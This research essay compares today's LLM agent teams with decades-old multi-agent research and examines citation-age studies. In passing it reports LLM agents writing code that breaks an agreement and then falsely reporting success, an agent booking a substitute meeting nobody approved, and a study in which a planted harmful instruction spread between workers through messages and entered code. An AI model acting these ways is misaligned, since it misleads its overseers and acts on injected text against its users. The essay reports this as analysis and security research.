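The best evidence concerns commitments that a program can check. In *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a leader divided a software project among three workers that could not message each other. Instead, each worker recorded useful discoveries and the interface of each part it was building, meaning the names, inputs and outputs that other code would rely on. The program running the agents rejected finished code that plainly differed from the recorded interface. When a worker opened a piece of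 code, the program also showed it the recorded discoveries about that code.

Suppose worker A agrees to supply prices in euros, then changes the agreement to cents. The program looks up which workers depend on A's prices, notifies them and doesn't let them finish until they have read the new version. This is STEAM's obligation to keep the team informed, except that ordinary code enforces it. It also resembles Munindar Singh's public commitments, which anyone with the record could check. But Xue and colleagues present it as a response to findings like CooperBench's, not as a revival of either idea.

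Xue and colleagues tested five models on three collections of projects and scored each finished program by the share of hidden tests it passed. A single agent averaged 0.471, and a team that wrote free-form messages averaged about 0.41. The team with checked records reached 0.521 but used 46% more tokens than the single agent. With the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, the checked team had only a small advantage. It scored 0.70 against the single agent's 0.71 on one collection and 0.68 against 0.65 on another, differences no larger than the variation between runs. When the leader could choose the size of the team, it gave 39 of 104 projects to a single worker, which saved 18.6% of the time overall and left the average score unchanged.

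*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) also explicitly revives the blackboard, crediting Hearsay-II and its successors. The system answers questions from collections of files too large for one agent to read. Each helper agent studies one group of files in advance. The main agent posts a request without choosing a recipient, and any helper with something relevant replies. The system solved 13% to 57% more problems than the best alternative, in a comparison that included an orchestrator that assigned the work.

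This result supports letting agents volunteer, but the design is only partly a blackboard. Salemi and colleagues kept helpers from reading each other's replies so that one wouldn't influence another, whereas Hearsay-II's specialists built on each other's entries. Sending a request to everyone and getting replies from those who can help is closer to the contract net's announcement and bids. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) proposes a fuller blackboard for LLM teams, with a shared store of partial solutions.

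The contract net itself is harder to transfer. *COALESCE* (2025) points out that an LLM agent's skills are qualitative and that it may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A courier's program can check whether its van has a tail lift before it bids, but an LLM agent bidding to repair a checkout page can't be sure it is able to do the job. The closest test is Economy of Minds, the market of agents that pay each other, where auctions brought only a modest gain on financial questions.

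The case for giving agents explicit beliefs and goals still rests mostly on argument. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) describe an agent booking a flight from Amsterdam to Paris. If its goal and limits are explicit, it can work out when it has tried every reasonable route, and stop. Otherwise it might book a flight via Rome. Dignum and Dignum suggest building a conventional agent that uses an LLM for the practical details of its actions and checks the results. AECP's gains support this division of labour, but they come from explicit agreements about code, and it is much harder to write down what counts as a reasonable trip.

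### Old problems that stayed open

*Fetch.ai* (Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues, 2025), a paper written partly by the company of that name, describes coordination as managing dependencies between agents' activities. For example, cleaning the whole house makes somebody else's job of cleaning the kitchen unnecessary, while using the only printer holds up whoever needs it next. The older methods manage such dependencies once somebody has identified them. Lesser and his colleagues, for example, knew from the start that vehicles cross from one station's area into another's. Two agents writing new software may discover only halfway through that their parts affect each other, and no method from the 1980s or 1990s reliably detects this in advance.

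A second old difficulty is knowing what another agent believes. Nilsson showed in 1981 how hard it was for agent A to represent what agent B knew about a ship. CooperBench's most common cause of failure is a version of this problem. One agent has heard the other's plan but doesn't work out what the other's copy of the program now contains. La Malfa and colleagues note that LLMs tend to use all the information they have without separating what they know from what others know. Better models may improve at this, but earlier research did not fully solve the problem.

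It also didn't solve the general problem of checking a colleague's work. A program can test whether a function has the promised inputs. But if worker A's prices are now in cents, they may still have the right type, and the program can't detect whether worker B has adjusted the checkout after reading the new agreement. Xue and colleagues leave that to the worker.

### What is new about language models

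When a program stores its intentions as plans in a database, a promise is a plan it has adopted. Ordinary code then carries out the plan or records a failure. An LLM agent's promise is a piece of text, and the model may later write code that doesn't follow it, then report success. Tambe had to deal with pilots that crashed, but not with pilots that falsely reported landing.

LLM agents also don't remember agreements automatically. Bădică and colleagues contrast this with the knowledge bases of the 1980s, where a fact, once entered, stayed until somebody changed it. If you tell a language model that a company has a new chief executive, it can use the fact in the current conversation, but its underlying knowledge stays the same. Developers therefore have to give the model the fact again whenever it matters, as AECP does with discoveries about code.

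A conventional agent that has no suitable action usually stops and asks. Dignum and Dignum describe an LLM agent that has to arrange a meeting with someone who turns out to be unavailable, so it arranges one with someone else. In a team, a wrong action can be worse than no action, because other agents may build on it before a person notices, and someone then has to find and undo everything that followed.

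Language models on a team can also persuade each other. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a team forecasting an event, in which criticism from the other agents wore down a correct minority view. The same happens in human committees, but Hearsay-II's specialists could not persuade each other, because they could only change a hypothesis's rating according to rules a programmer had written.

The same openness makes a team vulnerable to attack. Xue and colleagues planted a harmful instruction in one worker, disguised as something the parts needed in order to work together. In teams that used free messages, the instruction reached another worker in 19 of 20 cases, and in eight of them a worker put the harmful change into its code. The instruction never spread in teams without a message channel, though the test did not cover instructions hidden in the shared records or the code. An actor can only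 handle a message such as "withdraw 70" as its program specifies, but an LLM agent reads its teammates' reports and its own orders as the same kind of text.

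## Why did this work drop out of AI discussion?

The older work on agents left mainstream AI discussion for mostly ordinary reasons. Actors became a tool for software engineers, genetic algorithms became a separate field, and the agents of the 1990s understood too little to be useful to many people. Language models then solved much of that problem in a different way. But the older work never disappeared, and how far LLM researchers have forgotten it is harder to establish than its defenders suggest.

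### Who says that they have forgotten it?

La Malfa and colleagues make the most specific accusation, writing that the agent frameworks of large companies cite only machine-learning research, "taking little notice of decades of MAS [multi-agent systems] research". Their evidence is a white paper from Google, an engineering post from Anthropic and a product announcement from OpenAI. Companies write such texts for developers and seldom cite old research in them, whatever the subject.

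They also searched research from 2022 to 2025 for asynchronous agents, which, like actors, keep working without waiting for each other. They found 22 papers. For comparison, they mention a public list of more than 1,400 articles on LLM agent teams. Few researchers use the idea, then, but some may know it and prefer something else. Microsoft, for example, built AutoGen on actors but later moved to workflows in which agents wait for each other.

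In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) objects mainly to the vocabulary, arguing that "agentic AI" is often just a new name for AI agents, and "multiagentic AI" a new name for multi-agent systems. The paper supports this with a history of the field, including a 1995 definition of agents and the 2002 merger of several conferences into AAMAS, the field's main annual meeting. This history shows that the field came first, but not that newcomers ignored it. Some may have wanted a narrower word than "agent", which Botti applies even to a thermostat. A company that sells holiday-booking software has good reason to distinguish its product from such simple devices.

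Dignum and Dignum assessed how today's LLM agents use ten concepts from the older research. They rated six, including negotiation and reputation, as missing or rare, and the other four as shallow or improvised. They don't say which systems they examined, and some of their ratings are too harsh. They list voting as "not used", although researchers routinely have copies of a model vote on an answer. They also blame their own community, which they say has "failed to communicate and leverage their own work".

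Michael Wooldridge, a co-author of La Malfa's paper, was more optimistic in his 2026 keynote at AAMAS. He said that LLMs had "given new life to our old dream" and asked what lessons three decades of research could offer. In a talk that January, he presented today's agents as a continuation of earlier research, according to IAS@NTU's *Rethinking Multi-Agent Systems in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), an account from a Singapore university.

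These critics all have a stake in the argument, because they work on multi-agent systems and their field would benefit if others cited it more. Bădică and colleagues' warning about reinventing the wheel is also not independent evidence, since they quote La Malfa and Botti and add no measurements of their own.

None of them counted how many influential papers on LLM agents cite Hewitt, Minsky, Holland or the agents conferences. A fair count would start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as the most cited LLM agent papers of each year, because searching for the old names finds only papers that mention them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, traces today's teams to the contract net and FIPA and calls the old patterns "remarkably relevant". *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) cites Reid Smith's 1980 paper on the contract net.

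Even papers on systems that closely resemble older work do not always credit it. Zhuge and colleagues named Minsky as an inspiration for their teams, Qi and colleagues cited Holland for their market of agents, and Salemi and colleagues credited Hearsay-II for their blackboard. But the AlphaEvolve paper did not cite Holland, and Zhang and colleagues did not discuss the bucket brigade when they studied which agent had caused a failure. Papers on systems that resemble the older work less probably credit it less often.

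### Do AI researchers cite less old work than they used to?

Studies of citation age give firmer numbers, though on a broader question. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) covers about 71,500 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. The share of citations going to work at least ten years old fell from about 30% in 2014 to about 17.5% in 2021. The paper links this drop to the success of neural networks, and then of the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs.

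The number of old citations fell less than their share did, because reference lists grew by about 42% over the same seven years. For example, if a typical paper in 2014 had 20 references, six of them to older work, its 2021 counterpart would have 28, about five of them to older work. That is about one fewer old reference and nine more recent ones.

*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 fields between 1980 and 2023. In NLP, citation of older work had fallen 12.8% from its peak, and in machine learning 5.5%, but the average fall across the 20 fields was only 2.2%. So the change is widespread and strongest in AI. NLP is less unusual in the average age of the work it cites, which was 9.4 years, compared with 9.5 in medicine and engineering and 14.9 in history. Singh and colleagues had found an average of only 6.0 years, so the result depends a good deal on which papers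 count as NLP.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found an even steeper drop but interpreted it differently. In the AI papers they studied, the average age of a reference fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022, which they attribute to the speed of the research and not to a bias against old work. Arithmetic gives their explanation some support. If the number of relevant papers doubles every two years, half of them are always less than two years old, so a researcher who picked references at random would cite mostly new ones.

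Wahle and colleagues replied that growth doesn't explain the trend. They divided the average age by the logarithm of the number of papers, and the result for NLP still fell by 10.4%. This is a poor test, since dividing by a growing number lowers the result even if the ages stay the same. Their better evidence compares years with more papers to years with fewer. From 2000 to 2010, computer scientists tended to cite older work in the years with more papers, but from 2010 to 2020 they tended to cite newer work. Growth alone can't have caused both patterns.

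These studies end in 2023 or earlier, before most research on LLM agents. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) gives a more recent comparison of two fields with much the same task. Reward models score a language model's output during training, and evaluation metrics score output to measure quality. The work cited in 2025 papers was 5.0 years old on average in the older field of metrics and 3.6 years old in the newer field of reward models. About 62% of the citations in reward-model papers went to work less than two years old. Research on LLM agents may follow the same pattern, because it too took over a task that an older field had studied. Citation age doesn't show whether the neglected work was any good, which Wahle and colleagues say takes expert judgment.

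### What held back the agents of the 1990s?

Agents became a buzzword in the computing press around 1994, at about the same time as the World Wide Web. A consultancy forecast a large market for them by 2000, and three new conference series started between 1995 and 1997.

In 1999, two researchers at British Telecommunications asked how much of the promise had come true. Nwana and Ndumu, in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, imagined a personal travel agent, a program that arranges a journey from near London to the American east coast. It has to deal with the programs of airlines, hotels and car-rental companies. They went through the problems it would face, and LLMs have since changed most of them:

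| Problem | State in 1999 | With LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the airline's program | people kept the directories up to date by hand | agents can search the web, but companies still have to publish what their programs offer |
| Agreeing on types of message | KQML and FIPA ACL were vague and hard to test for compliance | agents use ordinary language, which is also vague |
| Agreeing on terms | few researchers worked on it | a model can usually infer the meaning from the context |
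| Connecting old databases | programmers did it mostly by hand | coding agents can write much of the connecting code |
| Planning and coordination | researchers had had considerable success | teams still often fail at it |
| Watching for strikes and storms | the news was in ordinary language, which agents could barely use | models read it easily |

The most serious problem was getting agents to agree on what terms meant. For an airline, a "first leg" is the first stage of a journey, while for a football club it is the first of two matches. A 1990s agent could tell these meanings apart only if a programmer had defined the term for travel and the other agent knew that the conversation was about travel. Nwana and Ndumu thought the lack of research on this problem might be "sheer escapism", since researchers preferred to study cooperation, negotiation and the logic of beliefs.

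Researchers had made the most progress on coordination, which was of limited use until agents could understand each other. LLMs made that possible, and the old research on coordination became relevant again just as a new group of people, most of whom had not read it, started to build teams of agents. This explains much of the present quarrel.

Programmers also had to enter most of what an agent knew. Bădică and colleagues call this the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Dignum and Dignum say that older agents were controllable but limited. For example, the travel agent might find a cheap connection that lands at Newark airport and leaves from Kennedy an hour later. The traveller would miss the second flight because the two airports are on opposite sides of New York. A programmer had to foresee this and add a rule, whereas a language model has probably learned it from its training text.

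Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues similarly argue in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) that the main obstacle was that individual agents couldn't reason well enough to make anyone want the elaborate standards that connected them. In the 2000s, the Semantic Web project tried to help by labelling the web's contents with meanings that programs could process, but the labels were expensive to write and hard to agree on.

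Petrova and colleagues also tracked how often certain terms appeared in computer science publications. Work on agent communication languages peaked in 2003, at 44 of every 100,000 publications, and work on semantic web services peaked in 2008, at 143. "Agentic AI" reached 807 in the first five months of 2026. These rates are hard to compare because "agent communication language" is a narrow technical term, while "agentic AI" is a label for a whole industry. The peak years are more informative, though the index is too incomplete before 2002 to rule out an earlier peak.

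The decline affected particular projects more than the field. Petrova and colleagues found steady interest in multi-agent systems for over two decades, and AAMAS held its 25th conference in 2026. But the field lacked well-known products.

James Hendler, who had co-proposed the Semantic Web in 2001, complained in a magazine column, *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?* (Hendler, 2007), that there had been much research and talk about agents but "few real-world implementations". In the next issue, McBurney and Luck (2007) replied in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!* that agent technologies were "pervasive, not missing". Both claims could be right if companies used the technology inside ordinary software without calling it an agent.

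Michael Luck later joined La Malfa and Wooldridge in accusing the LLM frameworks of neglect. Another researcher in the field is more willing to share the blame. The January 2025 blog post *Agents have come a long way…* complains that LLM research stands for "no past", as punk rock stood for "no future". But it also concedes that Hendler had a point, and that research on agents has had less impact than other parts of AI.

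### Where did the ideas go?

Actors moved from AI into software engineering. Programmers encountered them in Akka and Orleans, or something very similar in Erlang, as a way to keep a service running when parts of it fail. By the time Microsoft adopted actors for AutoGen, they were a standard technique.

Genetic algorithms had their own conference by 1985, and by 2025 AlphaEvolve could build on that field without naming Holland. The sociologist Robert Merton called this process "obliteration by incorporation", in which people absorb an idea so thoroughly that they stop naming its source. Holland lost some credit, but AlphaEvolve still benefited from his idea.

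Minsky left no field comparable to Hewitt's, and few people built what he described. LLM researchers often cite him, probably because *The Society of Mind* was a popular book with a memorable title, but they use few of his mechanisms. Judging by citations alone would therefore overstate his influence on today's systems and understate Hewitt's.

The literature on agents is also split. Petrova and colleagues describe multi-agent systems, the Semantic Web and LLM agents as three research communities with "disjoint publication venues". A researcher who follows the main conferences on language and machine learning could read for years without coming across an AAMAS paper. Searching may not help, because the terms differ. Someone who looks for "orchestrator" will not find the contract net, where the same role is called a manager.

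Such a split can develop even among people who share a method. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) looks at biologists who simulate many interacting individuals, much as Holland did in Echo. Their subfields were more separate, in both citations and authors, than if papers had been assigned to subfields at random. The paper suggests that differences in terminology make relevant work harder to find. It doesn't measure LLM research, but its findings make it plausible that the older work on agents could drop out of view without anyone rejecting it.

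LLM agents also developed quickly and partly outside academic publishing. Petrova and colleagues had to rely on announcements from companies and standards bodies for much of what happened in 2025 and 2026. If a paper proposed auctioning tasks, a referee at an agents conference would probably ask about the contract net, but a company can publish a guide to building agents without a referee. Wahle and colleagues suspect that preprints, which appear before peer review, have also encouraged people to cite recent work.

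The communities now have more contact. La Malfa's paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and Dignum and Dignum wrote theirs for a programme on LLM agent teams at another large AI conference.

### Did the forgetting do any harm?

The best argument that neglecting this work did little harm comes from Richard Sutton, who had helped to develop temporal-difference learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he drew on 70 years of AI research to argue that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so researchers can improve a program fastest by building in what people know. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and a few years later a more general method that can use the extra power overtakes the hand-built one.

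For the vocabularies of the 1990s, people at each company had to define terms such as "first leg" and agree on them with people elsewhere. Language models learned how people use such terms from huge amounts of text, without anyone writing definitions. Hand-built structure also seems to matter less as models improve. In Xue and colleagues' tests of software teams, checked agreements between agents helped on average but gave the strongest model only a small advantage.

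Sutton also wanted researchers to stop building "simple ways to think about" the world into AI systems, and listed "multiple agents" among his examples. He was objecting to hand-written theories of how to reason about others, such as the models of belief that Nilsson found so hard to write in 1981, not to dividing work among several programs.

The argument applies unevenly to Hewitt, Minsky and Holland. It is strongest against Minsky, whose forecast of growing interference in large networks failed. It barely applies to Holland, because Sutton recommended methods that discover things for themselves, as genetic algorithms do. Classifier systems lost ground because of flaws in how they learned, not because they depended on human knowledge.

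Hewitt mainly studied how separate components affect each other, a problem that more computation doesn't solve. Even if two models understand requests for money perfectly, both can read a balance of 100 before one withdraws 70 and the other 50, overdrawing the account. A better model also can't determine whether a courier's "yes" commits the company to deliver, because that depends on what the two companies have agreed.

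Some researchers have deliberately dropped parts of the older work. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) keeps the older model of agents with private memories, a channel between them and a policy that controls them, but it replaces the study of whether agents are rational with measurements of what they do when they run. This is sensible for language models, because a theorem about an agent that drops every intention it believes is impossible is of little use if nobody can list the agent's intentions.

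Wahle and colleagues would probably approve, because they think forgetting can make room for new ideas as long as researchers consciously decide what to leave out. Otherwise researchers risk needless reinvention, though the harm can be small. For example, the Ericsson engineers who reinvented something like actors were building telephone exchanges, where dropped calls would soon reveal a bad design.

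Forgetting earlier work does more harm when the resulting mistakes go unnoticed. If a lost update passes every test, for example, developers have no reason to look for the remedy that database designers found decades ago.
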